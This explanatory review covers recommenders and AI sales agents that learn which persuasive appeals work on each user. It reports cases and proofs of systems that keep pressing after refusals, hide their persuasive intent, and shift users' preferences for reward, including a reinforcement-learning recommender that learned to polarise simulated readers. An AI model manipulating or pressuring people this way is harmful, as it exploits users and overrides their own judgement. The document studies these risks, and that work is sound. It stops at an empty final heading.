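# Persuasive Recommenders That Learn from Each User's Acceptances and Refusals

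## How a system learns which appeals work on one person

A recommender system is software that selects a few products, songs or posts from a large stock to show a particular person. Most learn from what the person then does. Some also learn how to persuade, by recording which appeals the person has accepted, refused or ignored and using that record to word the next message. Reminder services and AI sales agents can work the same way.

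Suppose an online shop recommends a cookbook to a customer and mentions that a famous chef cooks from it. The customer clicks "no thanks". Two days later the shop recommends the same cookbook at the same price, but warns that only four copies remain. The shop has changed the appeal (how the message tries to persuade her) but not what it asks her to do. If she now buys the book, the software records that expert endorsement failed and scarcity worked. Over many exchanges, the shop builds a response history, a record of which items and appeals she accepted, refused or ignored. It can use that history to compute a persuasion profile, a set of estimates of how well each appeal works on her.

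### Ends and means

Kaptein and Eckles (2010), in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, distinguished between adapting ends and adapting means. A system that adapts ends changes what it offers, as the music service Pandora does when it picks songs to suit a listener's taste. A system that adapts means makes the same offer but changes how it persuades people to accept it. Human sellers often do this. Kaptein and Eckles describe a used-car salesman who tells one buyer that friends would admire a wreck and tells another that it is one of the safest cars on the road.

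Adapting ends, or choosing which items to recommend to each person, already steers people. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, point out that a short list of recommendations hides every other option, that ranking favours the items at the top, and that designers have no neutral way to present a choice. Adapting the means, or choosing which appeals to use on each person, adds two more problems.

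The first is reuse. Knowing a person's taste in books helps little in setting her exercise goals, but knowing that she defers to experts might help to sell her books, medicines and political candidates. In a scenario that Kaptein and Eckles imagine, a bookshop sells a customer's persuasion profile to a political party. The party then mails her endorsements from commentators and retired politicians, while her neighbour's leaflet stresses that everyone else in the neighbourhood votes for the party. For this to work, an appeal need not be equally strong in every setting. Leaving aside how compliant a person is in general, one can write the effect of appeal *a* on person *i* in setting *c* as

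effect(*i*, *a*, *c*) = average(*a*, *c*) + personal(*i*, *a*) + remainder(*i*, *a*, *c*)

Here the average is the appeal's effect on people in general in that setting, and the personal term is how much its effect on this person differs from that average. A profile estimates the personal term and carries over to new settings as long as the remainder is small. Kaptein and Eckles proposed this without testing it.

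The second problem is concealment. A shop benefits from telling a customer that a product is "recommended for you", but not from saying "we mention the chef because you usually give in to experts", since that reveals the intent to persuade and invites the customer to think harder. Kaptein and Eckles add that a learning system may deliberately send a message predicted to work less well, because the response will make the user's profile more accurate. The user of an exercise coach may then get worse coaching so that the company has a better profile to sell.

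Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper about robots, reserve the word "customisation" for settings that users choose themselves. By that definition, a customer who ticks a box to block countdown offers has customised the shop. She has less control when the shop infers from her clicks that countdowns work on her, because she may never learn that it did.

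### Six appeals, three requirements

Much of this research takes its list of appeals from the six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) used three of them in emails that reminded people to connect a wearable activity monitor to their computer. The lines below for scarcity, authority and consensus come from those emails; the other three are illustrations that make the same request.

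| Principle | Why it can work | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | People feel bound to return a favour | "We have given you a free month. Could you connect your monitor today?" |
| Scarcity | People value what is scarce | "make sure you do not miss out on your participation" |
| Authority | People tend to follow legitimate experts | "Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads of your activity data." |
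| Commitment and consistency | People try to act as they said they would | "In March you promised yourself a daily walk. Connect your monitor to see how it is going." |
| Consensus | People do as others do | "People like you who connect their activity monitor frequently … are more likely to benefit" |
| Liking | People say yes to those they like | "Anna, your coach, is looking forward to seeing your week." |

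Other authors have counted 40 principles, or more than 100, and the categories overlap. None of the six is inherently deceptive. A buyer who reads that a product is almost out of stock may correctly infer that many earlier customers judged it worth having. Psychologists call this the peripheral route to persuasion, in which a person follows a quick cue instead of weighing the arguments, as she would on the central route. The cue saves effort, but it misleads her when it is false or irrelevant.

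The case for choosing appeals person by person is that people respond to them very differently. Kaptein and van Halteren cite earlier experiments in which appeals to authority raised compliance on average but could lower it for up to 35% of people. Kaptein and Eckles imagine one such person, John, who is averse to authority. In their example, he subscribes to a digital exercise coach and exercises less after three weeks of a doctor's recommendations, so he would benefit if the coach stopped using them.

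To adapt in this way, according to Kaptein and van Halteren, a system has to meet three requirements:

- **Identify the user.** It need not know her name. A browser cookie, a phone's Bluetooth key or a camera with face recognition is enough to connect today's visitor with last week's.
- **Express one request through several appeals.** An exercise coach can ask the user to set a target, show her what her friends are doing or quote a fitness instructor. Designers therefore store the principle separately from its wordings, so that a result for one expert's advice also counts as evidence about the next expert's.
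- **Measure success.** Suppose the instructor's message tells a user to run for 30 minutes, and she runs for 20 minutes 14 hours later. The message may have half worked, or she may have been going to run anyway.

In their email trial, Kaptein and van Halteren counted a message as a success if the user connected the monitor within 24 hours of opening it, and as a failure otherwise. A user who missed the deadline because they were travelling would have counted as a failure of the appeal, as would one who was tired of reminders.

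The idea of learning which appeals work on one person predates the language models that now make it easier. The behaviour researcher B.J. Fogg had used the term "persuasion profiling" in lectures since 2004, and Kaptein and Eckles defined it and listed ethical concerns in 2010. In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein (2011) reported higher revenue from a web shop that learned profiles from behaviour, to his knowledge the first working system of its kind. Kaptein and van Halteren ran an email trial with 1,129 users in the first half of 2011 and published the results in 2012. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) describes three field deployments, and by then designers could build profiles from questionnaires as well as from behaviour. All of these systems adapted how they presented an offer. The email system chose from seven prepared messages, whereas a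 language model can write a new one each time. In *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a memory of which strategies had worked on each simulated insurance customer, and why, across more than ten years of renewals.

### What people do and what they say they want

A system that learns from clicks and purchases relies on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what a person does, rather than stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a recommender that has only a log of behaviour has to treat a person's choices as their preferences, as Samuelson proposed.

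The two kinds of preference sometimes differ. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analysed a public set of video-app logs and found videos with high watch times that viewers had flagged as unwanted. Software that judged videos by watch time would have counted these as successes. Music listeners can show a milder conflict, giving a song a thumbs-up and later skipping it. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) trained a model on Pandora data and compared the numerical codes the model learned for each kind of feedback. The code for a skip was close to the code for a thumbs-down (a similarity of 0.82, where 1 is the same direction) and far from the code for a thumbs-up (0.16). A skip therefore usually means something like dislike, but is not equivalent to it.

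Systems should not necessarily take what people say at face value. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media apps for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*. Three had switched personalisation off because of privacy or because they feared addiction, but all three switched it back on once the feed became dull. They may have misjudged what they wanted, or they may have given in to the pull they had tried to escape, and their clicks are consistent with either explanation.

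### What a refusal can mean

The customer who declined the cookbook may have meant any of several things, and each calls for a different next step:

- **Not this item.** She does not cook. The shop should offer something else.
- **Not now.** She gets paid on Friday. The shop should wait.
- **Not in this wording.** The chef's endorsement irritated her, or told her nothing she needed to know. A different appeal might help.
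- **Not from this sender.** She distrusts the shop, and no wording of its own will change that quickly.
- **Stop asking.** She wants no more messages of this kind.

Suppose a customer buys only when five conditions hold: the item, time, wording and sender are right, and the customer is willing to hear from the shop at all. Changing the appeal addresses only the wording, and a shop that logs just yes or no can't tell which conditions failed. Of the 32 possible combinations, 31 lead to a refusal, and the log records each of them as the same zero. An acceptance is ambiguous too, because some people say yes just to end the asking.

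The lost information also leads the system to credit appeals for sales they didn't cause. Suppose the customer refused on Thursday because payday was Friday, then bought on Saturday after the warning about the last four copies. She would have bought on Saturday with the chef's endorsement too, but the log records a failure for authority and a success for scarcity, and her profile now lists her as responsive to scarcity. If profiles carry over between settings, so does this mistake. A system could average out some of these errors by varying its appeals at random over many messages, but every one of those messages would be unwelcome to a customer whose refusal meant "stop asking".

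When people can answer in words, they readily separate these meanings. In *RESPER*, Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021) labelled 530 text conversations in which one paid online worker tried to get another to donate part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. They sorted the resistance into seven kinds. Some people doubted the charity ("My money probably won't go to the right place"). Others preferred to volunteer their time, were waiting for a cheque, had children of their own to support, or argued that richer people should pay. Many asked for information, sometimes to stall. Refusal without a reason was the rarest kind, making up about one in twenty of the resistance labels.

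The human labellers agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a careful reader can usually tell what a reply means from its text. Dutt and colleagues also found that the ways people resisted predicted whether they would donate better than the persuader's strategies did. A system that logs its own appeals in detail but records each reply only as a zero or a one therefore loses the more informative details of the conversation. However, the study covered only single chats between strangers, and its labelling scheme has no category for requests to stop asking.

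Most services let users respond with a button rather than in conversation. Of the 34 people whom Li and colleagues interviewed, 21 had used "Not interested". Some were objecting to the topic, others to advertising, poor quality or repetition in the feed. Twenty deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, and two of these avoided the button because they thought the post had value even if it did not interest them. Twelve stopped using an app or moved to another. One woman had to press "Not interested" repeatedly before her feed changed much, and suspected that the platform was testing whether she would notice. Silence is even harder to interpret. A participant in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) kept dismissing notifications because turning them off seemed like too much work.

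Recent sales agents hold full conversations but still reduce the outcome to a few categories. The simulated customers of Kirti and colleagues can voice a concern, ask for clarification or haggle over the premium, but the list of intents has only one entry for declining an offer, and each conversation's result is recorded as 0 or 1. The agent's memory also keeps notes on strategies and concessions. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a persuading agent based on three outcomes: acceptance, conditional acceptance and rejection, so the reward doesn't distinguish between kinds of refusal.

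### Persuasion, pressure, manipulation and coercion

How a system should treat a refusal depends partly on the kind of influence it uses. Persuasion, in the approving sense, gives a person reasons that she can weigh and reject. Coercion uses force or a threat to leave her no acceptable alternative. The difficult cases lie between persuasion and coercion. Jesse and Jannach note that Fogg's widely used definition of persuasive technology excludes both coercion and deception.

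Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness, and so bypasses the person's own judgement. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, similarly describe online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits vulnerabilities in how people decide. Philosophers dispute the details. *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticises what it describes as the most influential account, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. It also mentions counterexamples to the rival view that manipulation must be hidden.

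Pressure has no settled definition for systems of this kind. A working definition is repeating or strengthening an appeal after a refusal, or choosing appeals because they make refusal harder rather than because they give better reasons. An outsider can check for repetition by reading the messages in order, but needs to know what the system optimises to find out why it chose an appeal. The definition also covers some messages that few people would mind, such as a second reminder to someone who signed up for reminders, so a message that counts as pressure is not necessarily wrong.

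The boundary between pressure and manipulation is blurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes continual nagging and peer pressure among tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, and *Manipulation and Influence* discusses an account of manipulation as pressure. Nagging hides nothing, so it counts as pressure under the working definition but doesn't fit well with the account of manipulation as covert influence. The encyclopedia's list also includes doing someone a small favour so that she feels obliged to comply, which is Cialdini's principle of reciprocity.

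The second cookbook message could fall under several of these headings. If the book really is about to sell out and the customer had been meaning to think it over, the warning gives her a reason to decide now. If the shop sends it because countdowns make it hard for this customer to say no, that is pressure, even when the stock figure is true. If the figure is false, or the shop secretly exploits a fear of missing out that it has detected in her clicks, it is manipulation. The log would record an accepted scarcity appeal in every case.

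## Why a system that maximises acceptance can come to apply pressure

After logging a refusal, a shop still has to decide what to send next. The email system that Kaptein and van Halteren built decides with a short formula, which shows how a program designed only to maximise acceptance can keep asking people who have refused.

### From a response history to the next message

To fill in a user's persuasion profile, the system could take the share of past messages that worked for each appeal. That would be a poor estimate of the appeal's chance of success, because a new user has no past messages, and one ignored email does not prove that an appeal never works on her. The system therefore starts from a prior guess, μ, and gives it the weight of *M* imaginary messages. After *k* successes in *n* real messages,

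estimate = (*k* + *M*μ) / (*n* + *M*)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the user's unknown chance of responding to the appeal. The prior guess is a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 proportional to θ^(*M*μ − 1) × (1 − θ)^(*M*(1 − μ) − 1). The probability of *k* successes and *n* − *k* failures is proportional to θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^(*n* − *k*). Multiplying these two expressions adds their exponents and gives another beta distribution, whose mean is the estimate above.

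Suppose authority works on 70% of users but has worked on this user in only three messages out of ten. With *M* = 5, the estimate is (3 + 3.5) / 15, or 43%, which lies between her own 30% and the general 70%. As she receives more messages, her own record counts for more.

Kaptein and van Halteren set their priors after asking 80 people how motivating they found the messages. Authority started at 0.52, consensus at 0.50, scarcity at 0.47 and the neutral reminder, which used no special appeal, at 0.39. Each prior had a variance of 0.1. The variance of a beta distribution is μ(1 − μ) / (*M* + 1), so *M* is about 1.5 (1.4 for the neutral reminder). The prior therefore counts for no more than one or two real messages, and a single refusal cuts the estimate for authority from 0.52 to 0.31.

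To choose the next message, the system draws one random number from each appeal's distribution and sends the appeal with the highest draw. An appeal with few results has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high draw, so the system keeps trying it. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the system usually sends the most successful appeal. This is a bandit algorithm, a learning rule that repeatedly picks one of several options, observes a reward, and balances trying options against using the best one so far.

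The random draws make the order of messages unpredictable. A simplified rule, which always sends the appeal with the highest estimate, is easier to follow. If a user refuses everything, it does this:

| Message | Appeal sent | Estimate before | Estimate after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authority | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Consensus | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Scarcity | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 4 | Neutral | 0.39 | 0.23 |
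| 5 | Authority | 0.31 | 0.22 |

After four refusals the rule returns to authority messages, because the system must choose one of four kinds of message and cannot choose to send nothing. More refusals would not stop the messages, since the estimates shrink but never reach zero. In the real trial the reminders stopped after two failures in a row, but only because people had set that limit in advance.

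The system learns to drop an appeal that fails, which would help someone like John, the exerciser who is averse to authority. But it has no way to learn that it should drop the request itself.

### What a refusal costs

One remedy is to charge the system for each message that fails. Suppose an accepted message is worth 1 and a refused one costs *c*, to cover the user's irritation and lost time. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, sending is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). If the simplified rule can now choose to send nothing, the user who refuses everything gets this many messages:

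| Cost of a refusal (*c*) | Send only if the chance exceeds | Refusals before the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | It never stops |
| 0.1 | 9% | 27 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

At *c* = 1 the system stops after one refusal because the next best appeal, consensus, is at exactly 0.50 and would only break even. A system that also counted the information gained from each reply as a benefit would persist longer.

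The number of messages therefore depends heavily on *c*, which the system cannot estimate from acceptance data. Suppose two users each ignore four emails. One deletes them without a thought, while the other finds them upsetting. Their records are identical, so the formula gives both the same estimates whatever *c* is. Complaints and unsubscribe clicks would provide some information, but none about people who are annoyed and stay on the list without complaining. Someone has to choose *c*, and leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero.

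*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* gives a recent example of such a choice. Its persuading agent received 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 if the other party reached no decision and −3 for rejection. Adding 1 to each score and dividing by 4 converts them to the scale used above, with acceptance at 1, no decision at 0 and rejection at −0.5. This in effect sets *c* at 0.5, so pressing an undecided person for an answer raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a yes is above one in three. These points depend only on how the conversation ends, and in training it ended at the third rejection, so the first two rejections did not reduce this part of the agent's reward.

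A more general result explains why omitting something people care about from a system's objective matters more as the system gets better at its task. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine instructed to increase only some of them. The paper proves that if the machine's optimisation settles at some point, everything omitted from its instructions ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted quantity were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase one it was instructed to increase, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

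In one of their examples, a recommender's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but measure only the first two. Total value rises at first and then falls. In message systems, the customer's patience is plausibly an unmeasured quantity that the system can use up to gain sales. But the theorem applies only where the measured and unmeasured goals compete. If the message that sells best also irritates least, leaving out *c* does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who can keep revising the machine's instructions may avoid the loss.

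### Acceptances that people did not want

Penalising the system for refusals leaves another problem, which is that some people accept items they do not want. Suppose a shop tries two appeals for a product, one mild and one strong. Twenty percent of its customers want the product and will buy it whichever appeal they see. The other 80% do not want it, but 10% of them give in to the mild appeal and 40% to the strong one.

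| | Mild appeal | Strong appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who want the item and buy it | 20% | 20% |
| Customers who do not want it and buy it | 8% | 32% |
| Acceptance rate | 28% | 52% |
| Share of purchases that are unwanted | 29% | 62% |

The acceptance rate is the share of messages that the customer acts on as the system intends. A learner that maximises this rate will choose the strong appeal, and will do so quickly, because once about 30 customers have seen each appeal, the gap between the two rates is already about twice its standard error. But the mild appeal is better for customers if an unwanted purchase does any harm at all, since both appeals sell to everyone who wants the product. Penalising refusals would favour the strong appeal even more here, because it also produces fewer refusals.

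More data on purchases and clicks would not correct the mistake, but data on what happens afterwards might. *HGenPush* (2026), which describes an industrial system for sending push notifications about videos, concedes that clicks reflect initial interest but do not fully capture satisfaction. Its designers first gave more weight to videos that people watched for longer, but this made the system much less accurate at predicting clicks, and a standard score fell from 0.396 to 0.339. They then compared the videos that each user watched in the session after a click and rewarded the system for the relatively better ones. The score fell only to 0.394, and users finished and liked more videos. This improves on counting clicks, but finishing a video is still behaviour and can mislead in the same way as watch time.

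Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that relying on what users accept can mislead even a company that cares only about their happiness. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and stops when it has had enough, but it can stop only when the current item does not tempt the impulsive self.

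Suppose a user gets ten worthwhile items per visit on average, each worth 1.5 to her, when the same time spent elsewhere would be worth 1. If each item has a chance *p* of triggering her impulsive self, she consumes on average *p* / (1 − *p*) further items after she has had enough, each of which reduces her benefit by 1. Her net benefit per visit is then 5 − *p* / (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5 she consumes 11 items and her net benefit is 4. At *p* = 0.8 she consumes 14 items and her net benefit falls to 1. At *p* = 0.85 she expects to lose by visiting, so she stops opening the app. A company that tracked engagement would have seen it rise steadily until she left.

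Kleinberg and colleagues do not conclude that engagement is always a bad sign, since better content can also raise it. But the good and bad cases can look the same in the data.

### When changing people pays

In the examples so far, the customers' tastes stay the same. Over a longer period, a system can also gain by causing a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that results from the system's own recommendations or messages. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender whose designers score it on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, as the designers intended, or by making its readers more predictable.

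The incentive to apply pressure depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose a series of alarming messages loses a shop ten sales now, but leaves the customer so worried about missing out that she afterwards accepts 30% of offers instead of 20%. Each later offer then brings in an extra 0.1 sales on average, so the shop recovers the ten lost sales after 100 offers. The system would send the messages if it planned 500 offers ahead, but not if it planned only 50 ahead.

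Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a general version of this. In their setting, a person starts with one set of preferences, and a particular action by the system permanently changes them to another. The system's reward at each step is the person's evaluation at that moment. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, then over a sufficiently long horizon every optimal strategy changes the person's preferences.

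In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea at first, so showing him conspiracy content scores −100. Once the system has changed him, he likes the content, and each further showing scores 100. The system recovers its loss after two steps and is ahead after three. If it asks Bob at the end whether it served him well, he will say yes.

The obvious response is to let some other version of Bob do the judging. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for a system whose users can change, and found a weakness in each:

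| What the system tries to maximise | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's evaluation at each moment | It may pay to change her tastes |
| Her evaluation at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her evaluation at the start | It can trap her in views she would have outgrown |
| The evaluations she would have made had the system done nothing | It cannot aim to help her improve on that course, and can still influence her badly |
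| Her evaluation at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may permit almost no action |
| Her evaluation of the next step only | It can favour clickbait |
| One evaluation chosen as the correct one | Someone has to decide which is correct |
| Results that every possible version of her finds at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Judging everything by a person's original wishes has risks. If Charlie comes to a therapy chatbot with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses, a chatbot that follows his original wishes will encourage those patterns. Following original wishes can also change people in ways they come to regret. If Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, a system that serves this ambition will push him into a life that he dislikes once he is living it.

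### Preferences about preferences

In a purely formal description, Bob's case could look the same as that of someone who asks a teacher to help her love opera. The two cases may differ in what each person thinks of the change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and call for research on people's preferences about their own preferences (meta-preferences). Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a meta-preference that conflicts with her preference, as does someone who dislikes exercise but wishes she liked it.

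*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that preventing manipulation requires knowing how users want their own preferences to change. Earlier proposals penalised recommenders for moving people's tastes away from a baseline, such as the tastes they would have developed if shown a random selection. But some users welcome the change. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them would benefit from a recipe service that gradually changed his mind. Measuring how far his tastes had moved, and what had moved them, would not reveal that he wanted the change.

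People also care about how a change in their preferences comes about. Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes preference-change preferences. For example, a user of an exercise coach may want it to make her enjoy running. She may accept encouragement or information about her health as ways to do this, but object to messages that shame her for missing a day.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item would change a user should ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The recommender could also show her what it has concluded about her tastes and let her correct it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead uses people's meta-preferences to limit how a system may try to improve their well-being, including how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs.

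In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that clicks and the other behaviour recommenders rely on reveal little about people's meta-preferences, meaning which of their desires they endorse on reflection. He describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. Since she goes to work every day, her behaviour would suggest that she is committed to law. But Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves. An unexpected suggestion may lead someone like her to ask what she wants, particularly if the system explains the reason for it.

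Meta-preferences can also change. Ashton and Franklin consider them more stable than ordinary preferences, but note that an experience such as chronic illness can alter them. They also concede that a recommender might change a user's meta-preferences first, and then change her preferences with her apparent approval. Their argument shows that a system can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones by looking at the changes alone. But some safeguards don't require that distinction. For example, a system doesn't need information about a user's deeper wishes to stop when she asks it to.

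### Systems that look only one step ahead

The argument about changing people assumes that a system plans ahead, and many do not. The email system of Kaptein and van Halteren scores each message on its short-term result, so its scoring does not reward making a user more anxious this month in order to sell to her next month. It could still keep returning to appeals that she had refused, as in the first example, and if its log included unwanted purchases, it would favour the strong appeal in the second.

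A system that maximises acceptance could make a user more susceptible to pressure by accident. If scarcity messages happened to make her more afraid of missing out, she would respond to them more often. The system's estimate of how well they work on her would then rise, and it would send more of them.

Short horizons also cause problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust, and note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A system that looks only one step ahead picks clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead can account for the lost trust. A longer horizon therefore removes some reasons to influence people badly but creates others.

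It is also hard to make sure that a system is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which cooperating loses a learner half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A learner that maximises only its current score should never cooperate, and ordinary learners of this kind almost never did. The researchers then trained groups of these learners and, at intervals, replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of the learners now cooperated, because the selection process favoured those whose earlier choices had raised their later scores, even though none had begun to plan. In a simulated news recommender, the same process made readers' interests drift faster.

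A company selects in a similar way when it runs several versions of its message system and keeps the one with the highest quarterly sales. It will tend to keep a version that happens to make customers more compliant over the quarter.

### People who push back

Users' resistance can stop pressure from working. The simulated people in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* are designed to resist in this way. Commands and repeated arguments increase their reactance, the irritation and resistance people show when they feel their freedom to choose is threatened. If the persuader uses a strategy more than twice without progress, they become permanently immune to it. They also lose trust faster than they gain it. These rules are based on psychological research, but the details, such as the limit of two, are design choices. A system that deals with people like this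 has an incentive to stop repeating itself even if it isn't penalised for refusals.

People can also leave. Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, modelled a platform that earns more the harder it pushes, for instance by sending more newsletters, but loses a user for good once it exceeds her tolerance, which it cannot see. They proved that, if her tolerance is constant, the best policy is to choose one level of pressure and keep to it, rather than start gently and push harder for as long as she stays. If a higher level is worth trying on someone who has tolerated a lower one, it was worth trying from the start, because anyone who would leave at the lower level would also leave at the higher one.

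This rules out gradual escalation, but it does not protect everyone. The best level for the platform is the one that maximises the reward multiplied by the share of users who tolerate it. If tolerances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward equals the level, the best level is 0.5, and the platform drives away half of its users with its first message. If instead each user's tolerance varies randomly from one message to the next, every message risks driving the user away. The best level then falls to about 0.24 if a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. The threat of leaving therefore restrains a platform more when people's patience is unpredictable. It does little for someone who can't easily leave, such as a patient whose clinic sends reminders through one app.

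A less drastic form of resistance is to manage what the system learns. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it worked. People who heard that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who heard that it learned mainly from listening time. In a follow-up survey, nearly half said that they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignored things they liked to avoid receiving too many more. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives a theoretical example in which a viewer skips a few comedy videos she would enjoy because clicking on them would distort her later recommendations, and both she and the platform end up better off.

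Refusing offers to get better ones helps people who understand the system, but it makes their response histories harder to interpret. A shopper who has noticed that a discount follows every "no thanks" will refuse the first offer even when she wants the item, and her purchase will be wrongly attributed to the discount.

People might also guard against preference shift by reading less when they notice it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, is a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest opinion and what she has just read. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, she begins at −1, and the platform always recommends articles at +1. If she reads all of them, her opinion settles at about −0.14, most of the way to neutral. If she gradually stops reading, it returns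 to −1. If she cuts back only when she has drifted too far, it stays within the limit she has set.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the model to social networks. In this version, a user who stops clicking still hears from friends who still click, so the platform can reach her indirectly. She also misses content she would have enjoyed, so resisting is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her opinions.

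These results depend on the generous assumptions that she can tell how far she has moved from her original opinion and that that opinion pulls her back once she stops reading. The first assumption would not hold for Bob, who has become a conspiracy theorist and may think he has simply learned the truth.

### Appeals that give people reasons

People who change their minds have sometimes learned something. Krueger and colleagues state that they do not want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence, and Carroll and colleagues note that teaching assistants and therapy chatbots are meant to influence people. A system that maximises acceptance gains nothing from pressure itself, so it will use honest information whenever that works best. Whether honest information works best depends on which messages the system can send and how people respond to them.

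In the example of the shop with two appeals, the strong appeal could therefore be an accurate explanation that the product works with equipment the customers already own. As before, 20% of customers wanted the product from the start, and 40% of the rest now buy it, this time because they have found a good reason to. The acceptance rate is still 52%, but none of the purchases is unwanted. The shop's log would be the same in both cases, although 62% of the purchases were unwanted in the earlier one.

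## What happens when learners are trained on simulated users

A system rewarded when users accept its recommendations may have an incentive to pressure people or change their tastes, but an ordinary learning program will not necessarily learn how. Training one on real people to find out would be expensive and, where the likely harm is serious, unethical. Researchers have therefore turned to user simulators, programs that stand in for users while a system is trained or tested. Early simulators were a few lines of arithmetic, but most are now language models that play a person.

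### A recommender that polarises its readers

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023; first version 2021) call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions because this will earn it more clicks later. Under their test, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make a different recommendation, in at least one situation, in a world where recommendations had no effect on what people want.

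The simulated news service shows each user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation represents a user by three numbers, the chances that she will click on a post from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. The recommender earns one point per click.

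The simulated users change according to one rule. When a user sees a post from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on her own side's posts goes up, to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a greatly simplified version of Christopher Bail and colleagues' finding that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

The recommender used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. It had data on how many posts from each source a user had received and clicked on, but not on the user's click probabilities or the rule that changed them. It nevertheless learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts for another quarter, although they rarely clicked on these,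 and mostly left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom it had no way to polarise, mostly got centrist posts.

A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Each opposing post shown to the strong-left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3. Suppose eight of them raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to the 75% limit. The recommender loses 2.4 expected clicks on those eight posts, then gains 0.35 on each of the last 15, or 5.25 in total.

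This recommender was not instructed to polarise users, but in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) designed rewards to encourage manipulation, because a platform might one day want to change its users' opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much simpler recommender, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. It got about as many clicks. They consider this a further reason for concern, since their learner arrived at the polarising strategy each time they retrained it, even though a safer one worked about as well. The simpler recommender still polarised users slightly by accident, because about three of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing side.

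### Penalising a recommender for changing tastes

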